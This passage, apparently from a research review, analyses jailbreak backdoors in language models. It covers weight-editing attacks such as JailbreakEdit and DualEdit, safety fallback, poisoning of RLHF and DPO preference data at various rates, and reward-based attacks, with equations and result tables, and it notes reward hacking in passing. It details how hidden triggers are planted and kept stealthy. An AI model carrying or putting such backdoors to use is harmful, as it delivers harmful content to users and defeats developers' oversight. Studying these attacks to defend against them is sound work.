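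### What JailbreakEdit achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,174 harmful requests from three sets, Do-Anything-Now, Do-Not-Answer and Addition, and used an open-source classifier to judge whether each answer followed the request. After editing with the basic version of JailbreakEdit, Llama-2-7B followed 62.9% of the requests with the trigger and 10.9% without it, compared with 10.1% for the clean model. So at least 52% of the requests drew a harmful answer only when the trigger was present.

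The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered. Requests to the edited models included the trigger, but those to the clean model did not. The last row is the average over all the sets, weighted by the number of requests in each.

| Request set | Clean | ROME, adapted | MEMIT, adapted | JailbreakEdit, basic | JailbreakEdit, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Anything-Now | 14.4 | 51.8 | 60.0 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
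| Do-Not-Answer | 4.1 | 37.0 | 53.9 | 63.6 | 70.6 |
| Addition | 10.9 | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.2 | 69.2 |
| All requests | 10.1 | 53.2 | 56.6 | 62.9 | 71.5 |

The stronger version, which uses a larger set of agreeable openings, did best on all three sets of test requests. The basic version's lead over the older methods is less secure. On the Addition requests, adapted ROME beat the basic version by almost six points and came close to the stronger one. ROME's results differed by 30 points between sets, more than the overall gap between any two attacks, so the choice of test requests could easily change the ranking.

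On Llama-2-7B, none of the four attacks raised compliance on any set by more than two percentage points without the trigger. That makes them much better hidden than the fine-tuned backdoors of Kong and colleagues. The small effect without the trigger fits the mathematics of the edit, which hardly affects keys that don't resemble the trigger's.

#### The exception of Vicuna

Vicuna-7B had the highest success rate of the three models in the main comparison, at 86.8%, but its backdoor was the least well hidden. Without the trigger, the edited model answered 49.7% of the Addition requests, compared with 33.6% for the clean model. That difference of 71 requests out of 441 is too large to be chance. On the other two sets, the rate rose by only about three percentage points.

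Vicuna's backdoor looks weaker than its success rate suggests, because the model also gave harmful answers to some requests without the trigger. The share of all requests that drew a harmful answer only with the trigger was somewhere between 39% and 52%. For ChatGLM2-6B, that share was at least 56%, although its success rate was lower, at 76.2%.

Without the trigger, the same edit left Llama-2-7B almost unchanged and made ChatGLM2-6B slightly safer, so the leak doesn't seem to be a general property of editing. Vicuna's refusals were much weaker before the edit. A model that is already close to complying may need only a slight disturbance to do so, though Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

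#### Damage to ordinary answers

Chen and colleagues tested performance on harmless tasks with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found almost no change. Llama-2-7B scored 43.0% before the edit and 43.9% afterwards without the trigger. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) reproduced JailbreakEdit and measured the quality of free-form answers instead. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, Llama-2-7B's win rate fell from 14.0% to 5.1% and Llama-3-8B's fell from 33.2% to 10.5%. The edited Llama-3-8B also wrongly refused 22.8% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 4.0% before the edit.

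These results are compatible, because choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice test is much easier than writing a good answer. Someone who compared the edited model with the original in ordinary conversation could well notice the difference. But editing does not always do this much damage. In the same tests, adapted ROME lowered Llama-2-7B's AlpacaEval score only to 11.3% and barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's.

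### Why the opening words do not fix the answer

Because a language model predicts each token afresh from the text so far, the probability of an answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a prompt $x$ is a product of separate predictions:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

An edit aimed at the opening of the answer makes the first one or two tokens likely to express agreement, but it influences later tokens only indirectly. When the model reaches the tenth token, its context contains both the agreeable opening and the harmful request. Most of the weights that produce refusals are unchanged, so the model can still continue with "but I can't help with that".

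Even a small chance of refusing at each token adds up. Suppose a model has agreed to a request but has a 3% chance of switching to a refusal at each of the next 18 tokens. The chance that it never refuses is $0.97^{18}$, or about 58%, so about 42% of the answers would fail. An attacker who looked only at the opening words would count those failures as successes.

A factual edit doesn't have this problem, because once GPT-2 XL has written that the Space Needle is in Paris, the rest of its training favours a consistent continuation. On their project's web page, Meng and colleagues distinguish knowing a fact from repeating words by rote, since knowledge carries over to new contexts. By that standard, an edit that produces an agreeable word followed by a refusal has taught the model to say the word by rote.

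#### The connection with shallow safety alignment

Research on safety training seems at first to predict that an answer, once begun, would not turn back into a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compares safety-trained models with their base models and finds that the training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. Such a model can pass ordinary safety tests, but its protection quickly fails if something makes the answer begin without a refusal. Qi and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments had already suggested that safety training makes shallow changes, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way.

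A common test is to write the first words of a harmful answer and let the model continue. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), for example, does this with openings of three lengths. It contrasts shallow alignment with a method that spreads the safety effect over every position in the answer.

A model's safety is concentrated in the first few tokens of its answer but not confined to them, so changing the opening does not always prevent safety fallback. This shallow alignment helps to explain why tying a trigger to a single word worked for 53% of the requests to Llama-2-7B. The failures suggest that some tendency to refuse remains later in the answer. A word of agreement may also be too short to extend past the protected tokens, and unlike the start of a harmful answer, it does not commit the model to any harmful content.

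Chen and colleagues' results support this. They looked at the most probable first tokens after each edit and found that, with adapted ROME, an agreeable word ranked first and a common beginning of a refusal ranked second. In one example from the basic version of JailbreakEdit, the model said it would give instructions and then refused. When the target included more openings, the model answered the same request. They attribute such reversals to the model paying too little attention to the trigger.

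### How often models fall back, and how researchers count it

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) named safety fallback in *DualEdit* and tried to reduce it. They define the safety fallback rate as the share of answers that begin with agreement but later contain a refusal or a contrasting expression. In the preprint, *Mitigating Safety Fallback in Editing-based Backdoor Injection on LLMs* (2025), contrasting expressions include words such as "but" and "however".

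Jiang and colleagues also tracked the probability of refusal words throughout the answer. With the earlier attacks, it often rose between about the 10th and 27th tokens, well after the opening words of agreement. Attention to the trigger weakened after the first few tokens. This may explain the rise, because the edit acts at the trigger's position and affects later tokens mainly through attention to that position. But the measurements only show that the two changes occur together.

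DualEdit edits a model to make agreement more likely and refusal less likely. Jiang and colleagues compared it with four earlier editing attacks on three models and three sets of harmful requests. DualEdit's attack success rate ranged from 59% to 88% and was the highest in eight of the nine combinations of model and request set. The exception was one request set on Llama-3.1-8B, where adapted MEMIT reached 61.3% and DualEdit 59.1%.

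Fallback became less common but did not disappear. The table below gives the range of the safety fallback rate, in per cent, across the three sets of requests.

| Model | Unedited | JailbreakEdit | DualEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85–96 | 44–59 | 18–38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75–94 | 48–67 | 28–54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83–92 | 31–50 | 27–33 |

If the average rates are taken literally, 50% of answers with JailbreakEdit and 31% with DualEdit started with agreement and then turned into something else.

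The first column gives 96% for the unedited Llama-2-7B. That model normally refuses harmful requests from the start, so it can't begin by agreeing in 96% of its answers. The measure must be counting many plain refusals, so for an edited model it may include answers in which the backdoor never took effect.

The fallback rate also seems to include successful attacks. On one set of requests, Llama-2-7B edited with DualEdit had an attack success rate of 81.6% and a fallback rate of 37.6%. These add up to 119%, so if both rates cover all the answers, at least 19% of the answers count as both a success and a fallback. Some of these may be harmful answers that contain a "but" or end with a warning. Several of the JailbreakEdit answers that Chen and colleagues published contain the harmful content followed by a remark that it is illegal.

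The fallback rate therefore counts plain refusals, genuine reversals and harmful answers with a caveat together. It is still useful for comparing attacks on the same model, and DualEdit had the lowest rate in all nine combinations. However, the rate doesn't measure how many answers became useless to the attacker.

Jiang and colleagues' results also weaken the case for JailbreakEdit's broader target. Adapted MEMIT had a higher success rate than JailbreakEdit in six of the nine combinations, including all three on Llama-2-7B, but Chen and colleagues had found that JailbreakEdit outperformed MEMIT on every set of requests to Llama-2-7B.

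### Is the weakness in editing or in the target?

The attacks so far all target particular words. JailbreakEdit and DualEdit use more words than adapted ROME, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that DualEdit still focuses on short, agreeable phrases that match fixed templates. If this choice of target causes safety fallback, an edit with a different target should reduce it, but if the cause is changing only a few weights, every edit should have the problem.

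Two papers from the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) describe edits with a different target. In *Rejection-to-Acceptance Transition*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier attacks depend heavily on how many opening phrases the attacker ties to the trigger, and that the attack takes more resources as that number grows. Their method, JEST, moves the model's internal state from a region associated with rejecting requests to one associated with accepting them. They report stronger jailbreaks than with earlier editing methods across several models and datasets. The edited models were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreak prompts, which could make the backdoor easier to detect if this also holds without the trigger.

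Yin and colleagues similarly point out that forcing an agreeable opening does not guarantee a harmful answer, because the model's safety mechanisms are intact and can take over again within a few tokens. When the trigger is present, their edit reproduces the internal difference between complying and refusing. A mathematical restriction called a null-space constraint is meant to keep the edit inactive on prompts without the trigger.

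They also measure fallback differently. They use a list of keywords to count the answers that appear to comply at the start, then subtract those that a stricter judge accepts as harmful and specific. The difference includes evasive answers as well as refusals. In one of their examples, a model edited with JailbreakEdit agrees to a request and then gives advice on how to avoid the harm.

Yin and colleagues tested five attacks on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using four sets of requests. The table shows each attack's average results, in per cent, over the 12 combinations of model and request set. The first column is the attack success rate plus the fallback rate.

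| Attack | Appears to comply at first | Attack success rate | Fallback | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 34 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| ROME, adapted | 61 | 39 | 22 | 16 |
| JailbreakEdit | 72 | 44 | 28 | 15 |
| DualEdit | 75 | 55 | 20 | 20 |
| Fine-tuning | 72 | 49 | 22 | 4 |
| Null-space steering | 76 | 67 | 9 | 17 |

Apart from adapted ROME, the attacks were about equally good at producing an agreeable opening. Of the answers that appeared to comply at first, 38% failed the stricter test with JailbreakEdit, 27% with DualEdit and 12% with null-space steering. Null-space steering also changes weights by direct calculation, so this kind of model editing does not have to cause a large amount of fallback.

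With fine-tuning, 31% of the answers that appeared to comply at first failed the stricter test, more than with DualEdit, so safety fallback is not unique to editing. It isn't inevitable with fine-tuning, though, since Zhang and colleagues' conventional fine-tuned backdoor succeeded on nearly all triggered requests to Llama-3.1-8B, also under a strict judge.

The most likely explanation is that fallback depends on how much of the answer the attack influences. The usual fine-tuning loss covers every token of the desired answer, while the earlier edits optimise only the opening. An edit that targets the model's internal state does not specify any words, but it can affect the whole answer if that state makes compliance more likely in general. This would also explain why JailbreakEdit worked better on Llama-2-7B when Chen and colleagues added more openings to the target without changing how the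 method edits the weights.

The evidence falls short of proof because Yin and colleagues' method not only uses a different target but also calculates the weight change differently and has an adjustable strength. Isolating the target's effect would require comparing a target made of words with one based on internal states, using the same editing procedure for both. Some of the baseline results may also not be independent. Several of the success rates that Yin and colleagues report for ROME and JailbreakEdit on Llama-2-7B are identical, after rounding, to those of Jiang and colleagues, even though the two groups describe different judges.

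The improvement also varied between models. On Llama-3-8B, null-space steering had a fallback rate of 3% to 7%. On Llama-2-7B, the rate was 13% to 18%, about the same as for the clean model, so it is hard to tell whether the remaining cases were reversals or an effect of the measure. On Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning had a higher attack success rate than null-space steering on two of the four sets, even though it had more fallback.

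Targeting an internal state that represents compliance in general is more powerful than targeting a single agreeable word, but it can make the backdoor less stealthy because the effect is harder to confine to prompts that contain the trigger. When Yin and colleagues removed the null-space constraint from their edit of Llama-3-8B, the false-trigger rate on one set of requests rose from 2.3% to 63.7%, almost as high as the attack success rate of 65.5%. The model had largely stopped refusing, with or without the trigger.

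## How poisoned human feedback plants a trigger, and why the output degrades

Unlike attackers who fine-tune or edit a model, annotators in RLHF can't write its answers or change its weights. They only judge which of two answers is better. The developer uses thousands of these judgements to train a scoring model, then trains the language model to maximise its score. Rando and Tramèr showed that dishonest annotators can still plant a universal jailbreak backdoor, but in their experiments this required corrupting about 5% of the data, compared with about 0.5% to mislead the scoring model. Some of the backdoored language models also gave answers too short or repetitive to be useful.

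### From preferences to a trained model

RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which produces a model that can converse but isn't reliably safe. The developer then trains a reward model on annotators' choices between answers, and uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gives the language model's answers.

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y^+$ the answer the annotator preferred and $y^-$ the one the annotator rejected. The reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives an answer the score $r_\phi(x,y)$. Training minimises the pairwise loss

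$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ again turns any number into a probability. The expression inside the logarithm is the reward model's estimate of the probability that an annotator would choose $y^+$. If both answers have the same score, the estimate is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores three points higher, the estimate is 95% and the loss falls to 0.05. Only the difference between the scores matters.

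The language model $\pi_\theta$ then learns to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The penalty is necessary because a reward model only approximates human judgement, so without it the language model could drift towards strange text that scores well but that no annotator would want. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for this step, and added a term that helps the model keep its general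 language ability.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a harmful answer $h$ and a safe answer $s$, this gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(h\mid x)}{\pi^*(s\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)}\; e^{\left(r_\phi(x,h)-r_\phi(x,s)\right)/\beta}$$

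Suppose the starting model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time and the safe one 99% of the time, and $\beta$ is 1. If the reward model scores the harmful answer half a point higher than the safe one, the ideal model gives the harmful answer 1.6% of the time. If the gap is five points, the ideal model gives it 60% of the time. The reward model ranks the harmful answer first in both cases, so a test that only checks the ranking would not detect the difference.

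### Where a dishonest annotator acts

Rando and Tramèr's attacker works only at the annotation stage, by adding the trigger to harmful prompts and reversing the labels. If $y^+$ is now the answer an honest annotator would prefer, and $t$ is the trigger, the attacker wants a reward model for which

$$r_\phi(x,y^+) > r_\phi(x,y^-) \quad\text{but}\quad r_\phi(x+t,y^+) < r_\phi(x+t,y^-)$$

Only the attacker uses the trigger, so all the triggered pairs teach the reward model the same reversed preference. The honest annotators' pairs teach it to penalise harmful answers when the trigger is absent. An attacker who poisons supervised fine-tuning may have to add refusals to create this contrast, but ordinary preference data already contains it.

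The attacker has much less control over the final step. The language model now learns from new answers that it writes and the reward model scores, rather than from the answers the annotator chose. A poisoned reward model can give harmful answers high scores, but the attacker doesn't determine their wording, length or quality. If the language model never writes a harmful answer to a triggered prompt during training, the reward model can't reinforce one.

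### Poisoning the reward model is easy

Hiring annotators was too expensive, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on a public dataset from Anthropic. It contains about 42,500 conversations in which annotators had chosen the more harmless of two answers. They added a trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels for those prompts. They then trained reward models based on Llama-2 7B and 13B and tested them on about 2,200 other pairs, with and without the trigger.

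The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model gave the original annotator's preferred answer the higher score.

| Data poisoned | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
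| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the data (212 conversations) cut the 7B reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs from 73.3% to 42.5%. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so a developer who tested it on ordinary pairs would see nothing wrong. The larger model was no more resistant. Poisoning only the most harmful conversations did not consistently help the attacker. Six other triggers gave similar results.

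At 0.5% poisoning, the accuracy of 42.5% indicates that the trigger mostly cancels the reward model's preference for harmless answers and creates only a weak preference for harmful ones. A reward model whose rankings did not depend on harm at all would score about 50%. Fully reversing the clean model's rankings would give a score of about 27%, because the clean model already ranks about 27% of pairs differently from the annotators. The reversal is almost complete at 5% poisoning.

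### Poisoning the language model is harder

Rando and Tramèr then used the 7B reward models to train 7B and 13B language models. They gave each language model 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model, as in their fine-tuning control. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so that any difference in score would come from the answers.

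At both model sizes, the universal backdoor appeared only when the researchers poisoned at least 5% of the data, and it was stronger at 10%. That 5% is more than 2,100 conversations, which they think may be impractical for a real attacker. They judged success by the gap between scores with and without the trigger, so the 5% threshold does not correspond to any particular share of requests answered. They released their poisoned models, and other groups have since measured success rates on them.

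The reward model's accuracy can't explain why 5% poisoning worked and 4% did not. For the 7B reward model, accuracy on triggered pairs was nearly the same, at 30.4% with 4% poisoning and 28.2% with 5%. But extra poisoned data makes the reward model more confident in its reversed judgements, and the exponential in the formula above magnifies any difference in scores. The extra data also puts more triggered prompts into the final stage, giving the language model more chances to write a harmful answer and be rewarded for it.

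At 3% poisoning, the backdoor appeared after a second pass of reinforcement learning. The reward model was presumably the same, which suggests that these extra chances matter. Rando and Tramèr also explain RLHF's robustness by noting that honest annotators often disagree, so the process already has to tolerate a fair number of contradictory labels.

#### How far the backdoor generalises

At 5% poisoning, the backdoor worked on prompts outside the training data, and Rando and Tramèr say it also worked on unseen topics. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, because supervised fine-tuning on the same data had not produced a universal backdoor.

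Their backdoor for a single topic, murder, complicates this explanation because it had limited effect on other kinds of harm. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't automatically make a narrow backdoor universal, and the variety of the poisoned conversations seems to matter too. A random 5% of the dataset probably includes most of the kinds of harm it covers, and the test prompts came from the same dataset, so they were a weak test of whether the backdoor works on new kinds of harm.

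The researchers also wondered whether training only for harmlessness limited the backdoor, since a model could learn to avoid answering altogether. At 3% poisoning, training for helpfulness as well did not change how well the backdoor generalised.

### What the attack takes for granted

The attack assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the final stage. With new prompts, the trigger would probably never appear there, and the reward model's hidden preference would have no effect. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that this reuse matters. Its attack used poisoned preference data, without any trigger, to make a model mention a chosen company or group positively or negatively. Using separate data for the reward model and the language model weakened the attack.

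The attack also depends on nobody checking the labels. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and compared the answers. If a second person compared them, the attacker could still insert the trigger but would lose control of the label. Filtering out harmful prompts is not a solution, because the data deliberately includes them to teach the model to refuse.

Feedback is harder to check when developers train models on ratings from ordinary users. In one experiment in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), 10% of 2,000 preference pairs carried poisoned user feedback, and the planted content appeared in 5% of the model's open-ended answers. This attack added false knowledge rather than a jailbreak backdoor, but it required no special access.

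#### A retest that failed to reproduce the backdoor

Poisoned preferences may not be enough by themselves. In a more recent study, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same Anthropic data and checked by hand whether models complied with 250 harmful requests. When they poisoned only the preference data used for the reward model and PPO, the attack almost never succeeded, even at a 5% poisoning rate.

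A difference between the starting models may explain this. In their main experiments, Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned conversations in the initial supervised fine-tuning for simplicity, so their starting model had already been trained on harmful answers paired with the trigger. They state that the attack works without this step. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages, the backdoor appeared in their larger models. On Llama-3 8B, answers with and without the trigger differed in harmfulness only if both stages contained poisoned data. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted even with 10% of the preference data poisoned.

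The formula for the ideal model predicts this dependence. The reward multiplies the probability that the starting model gives each answer, so it has little effect on an answer that is almost impossible to begin with. Sanderson and colleagues started with models trained on thousands of explicit refusals, which probably made harmful answers rare. By contrast, Baumgärtner and colleagues included their desired answers in the initial fine-tuning, and a single round of optimisation against the poisoned reward model doubled the frequency of those answers in most experiments. Reinforcement learning seems to be much better at amplifying a planted behaviour than at creating one from nothing.

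### Why the answers degrade

Rando and Tramèr call RLHF a brittle process and publish examples of what went wrong. Some answers were only a few uninformative words or a string of dots, some repeated the same phrase, and others agreed to a request but did not carry it out. Given a prompt with the trigger about how to steal clothes from a shop, one model produced a long, repetitive list of places not to steal from.

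Reward optimisation can cause some of this degradation without poisoning. In one sample, both unpoisoned models answered a harmful question with "Sorry, what?" The reward model in the main experiments was trained only on judgements of harmlessness, so nothing in its training data favoured a more informative refusal over this harmless reply. It was also trained on answers written by Anthropic's models, not by the models it later scored, so it may have scored odd replies unreliably because they were rare in its training data.

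The researchers tried to limit the problem by giving the reward model some degenerate answers to reject and by adjusting the drift penalty, but some bad answers remained. They suggest that repeated rounds of human feedback would help, because annotators would also rate these answers poorly.

#### What poisoning may have added

The replies that consisted only of dots are harder to explain. In at least three of the published samples, both models with 10% poisoning gave such a reply to a harmful prompt that lacked the trigger, while the models with less poisoning, or none, wrote at least a few words. Poisoning may therefore have made an existing tendency worse.

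However, the two models are not independent evidence, because Rando and Tramèr used 7B reward models to train language models of both sizes, and a quirk in a single reward model could have affected both. They also present only one model for each size and poisoning rate in the main comparison, and the process is so brittle that two runs with the same data might turn out differently. Training several models at each rate and comparing the length and content of their answers would help separate the effect of poisoning from chance.

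The average reward did not reveal this problem, because a row of dots is harmless and a measure of harmlessness need not penalise it. An auditor who read the answers would notice the dots immediately. Rando and Tramèr report that the average reward on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same as poisoning increased, and they treat this as evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect. But stealth also requires a poisoned model to behave like the clean model, so the models with 10% poisoning can't be called stealthy merely because they remained harmless.

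The same measure is a poor guide to how usable the answers are when the trigger is present. A two-word endorsement of violence can score as very harmful without helping anyone commit it. In the published samples, triggered answers at 10% poisoning were often just a few words long, while several of those at 5% were longer. So the larger difference in scores at 10% may not mean the answers were more useful to an attacker.

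Counting compliant answers does not solve this problem. Sanderson and colleagues counted the reply "I'm here to help with that request" as a success, although it contains no help. They acknowledge that their success rate ignores how detailed an answer is, and they measure detail separately with a clean reward model.

The basic difficulty is that the attacker changes only whether harm scores well or badly, and does not control the rest of the reward. Ji and colleagues attribute the weakness of this approach to poisoned reward models that do not accurately represent what the attacker wants. But the short replies from unpoisoned models suggest that an unpoisoned reward model can have a similar problem.

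### Does the 5% threshold hold without a reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution given earlier. Solving that equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

When this expression replaces the reward in the pairwise loss, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel, because both answers belong to the same prompt. The result is a loss that depends only on the language model and its starting point:

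$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO trains the language model directly on the annotated answers. A pair with swapped labels makes the harmful answer more likely relative to the safe one, even if the model would never have written that answer itself. The annotator still can't write the answers, but the backdoor no longer has to pass from a reward model to the language model, a step that can fail. An attack on DPO would therefore probably need less poisoned data than one that goes through a reward model.

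*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) used the same Anthropic data and concluded that DPO is about as robust as PPO when the attacker poisons pairs at random. With either method, the attacker must poison roughly 4% to 5% of the pairs. The paper is better known for finding that 0.5% can be enough, but only if the attacker chooses which pairs to poison using a model already trained on the clean data.

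The table shows their results for Llama-2 7B after five passes through the data. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5. The reward gap is how much more harmful answers are with the trigger than without it, as scored by a clean reward model, so a larger gap means a stronger backdoor.

| Data poisoned | GPT-4 rating, random pairs | GPT-4 rating, selected pairs | Reward gap, random pairs | Reward gap, selected pairs |
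|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

With random pairs, there was little sign of a backdoor at 1% poisoning but clear signs at 4%. The researchers published no results for rates in between, so a backdoor might already appear at 2%. Their comparison of DPO and PPO used 10% poisoning, where both methods were equally vulnerable. Because that rate is well above either threshold, the comparison can't show that the thresholds are the same.

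The retest by Sanderson and colleagues suggests that DPO does have a lower threshold. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning only the DPO data gave an attack success rate of 92.8% at 1.5% poisoning and 100% at 2%. Poisoning only the data for the reward model and PPO failed even at 5%. This comparison is more informative because both attacks used the same preference data and the same way of judging answers. However, the DPO figures come from one small model, which resisted the PPO attack even when its fine-tuning data was also poisoned.

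The evidence for a 0.5% threshold is less convincing. Selected pairs at 0.5% did better than random pairs at 5% by GPT-4's rating, but much worse by the reward gap. The selected pairs also needed repeated training, since after two passes their GPT-4 rating was only 2.09, against 1.99 for random pairs at the same rate. The most influential pairs for Llama-2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, so an annotator who knows nothing about the target model can't count on selecting the right ones.

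Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that weakening the drift penalty strengthened the backdoor, as the mathematics predicts. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes making DPO itself resist poisoning by removing the preference pairs that most influence training, or giving them less weight.

#### A threshold may be a steep curve

Other work on poisoned preferences suggests that there may be no sharp threshold. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models, mainly with DPO. In one type of attack, the trigger made a model mention a particular company or political topic. The frequency of these mentions grew roughly exponentially as the share of poisoned data increased.

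Their fitted line implies that Llama-3-8B would mention one company name in about 0.3% of answers at 1% poisoning, 4% at 3% poisoning, 19% at 4% and 79% at 5%. An experimenter who tried only a few rates could easily conclude that the backdoor suddenly appears at 5%. Rando and Tramèr's threshold could have a similar explanation, although jailbreak backdoors may not follow the same curve, and the fit was poorer for some other combinations of model and target.

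Vulnerability also varied greatly between models. At 3% poisoning, the trigger raised the frequency of the planted mentions by less than one percentage point on average for Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more resistant in some families and less resistant in others. A threshold measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict the threshold for another, even with the same training method. Fu and colleagues' attack also made Llama-2 7B less harmless when it was trained with DPO or any of four related algorithms, including one designed to tolerate incorrect labels.

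Percentages can also mislead when datasets differ in size. Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues report in *AdvBDGen* that poisoning 3% of the data produces effective backdoors under DPO, although the success rates they plot are roughly 60% or lower. Their main training set had about 75,000 examples, so 3% was about 2,250. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,130. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the models, data and training methods all differed. But Souly and colleagues found that in supervised fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Nobody has yet tested this for preference data by adding honest pairs while keeping the number of poisoned pairs fixed.

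## What changes when fixed rules replace the reward model

Rando and Tramèr's attacker could influence the reward only by mislabelling pairs of answers, but an attacker who runs the whole training process can compute the reward directly. Ji and colleagues did this in September 2025 with bi-GRPO. Their backdoors worked on nearly every harmful request and mostly stayed hidden, and judges usually preferred their answers over those from earlier attacks. However, some of this evidence comes from the same classifier that supplied the training reward.

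### Learned rewards and fixed ones

A learned reward model can misjudge answers unlike those in its training data, whereas a rule applies a set procedure. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used rules to train a reasoning model. A program compared the model's final answers to maths problems with the known solutions, and ran its code for programming problems on a set of tests. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen language models exploit such reward models during large-scale training, which is known as reward hacking.

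Rules of this kind need something definite to check. An essay has no single correct version for a program to compare it with, so Guo and colleagues used learned reward models for general helpfulness and safety. They introduced the preference-based reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on it could lead to reward hacking.

Harmful compliance has no answer key either, so Ji and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an existing classifier that takes a request and an answer and labels the answer safe or unsafe. They call the resulting reward rule-based. It is fixed in that the attacker neither trains the classifier nor changes it during the attack. But Llama Guard is a language model with 8 billion parameters, and it serves much the same purpose as DeepSeek's safety reward model, which was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.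 Under DeepSeek's distinction between rule-based and model-based rewards, bi-GRPO's main reward is model-based.

An attacker who uses an existing classifier still gains direct control over how each label counts, whereas a poisoned reward model may learn only weakly to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present.

### How GRPO compares several answers

The "GRPO" in the name stands for group-relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as an alternative to PPO that needs fewer computing resources. PPO normally trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward, then reinforces answers that do better than predicted. GRPO replaces that model's prediction with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same prompt.

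For $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the relative advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model answers "What is 17 × 6?" four times, and a program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If one of the four answers is correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

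| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Relative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 96 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 107 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

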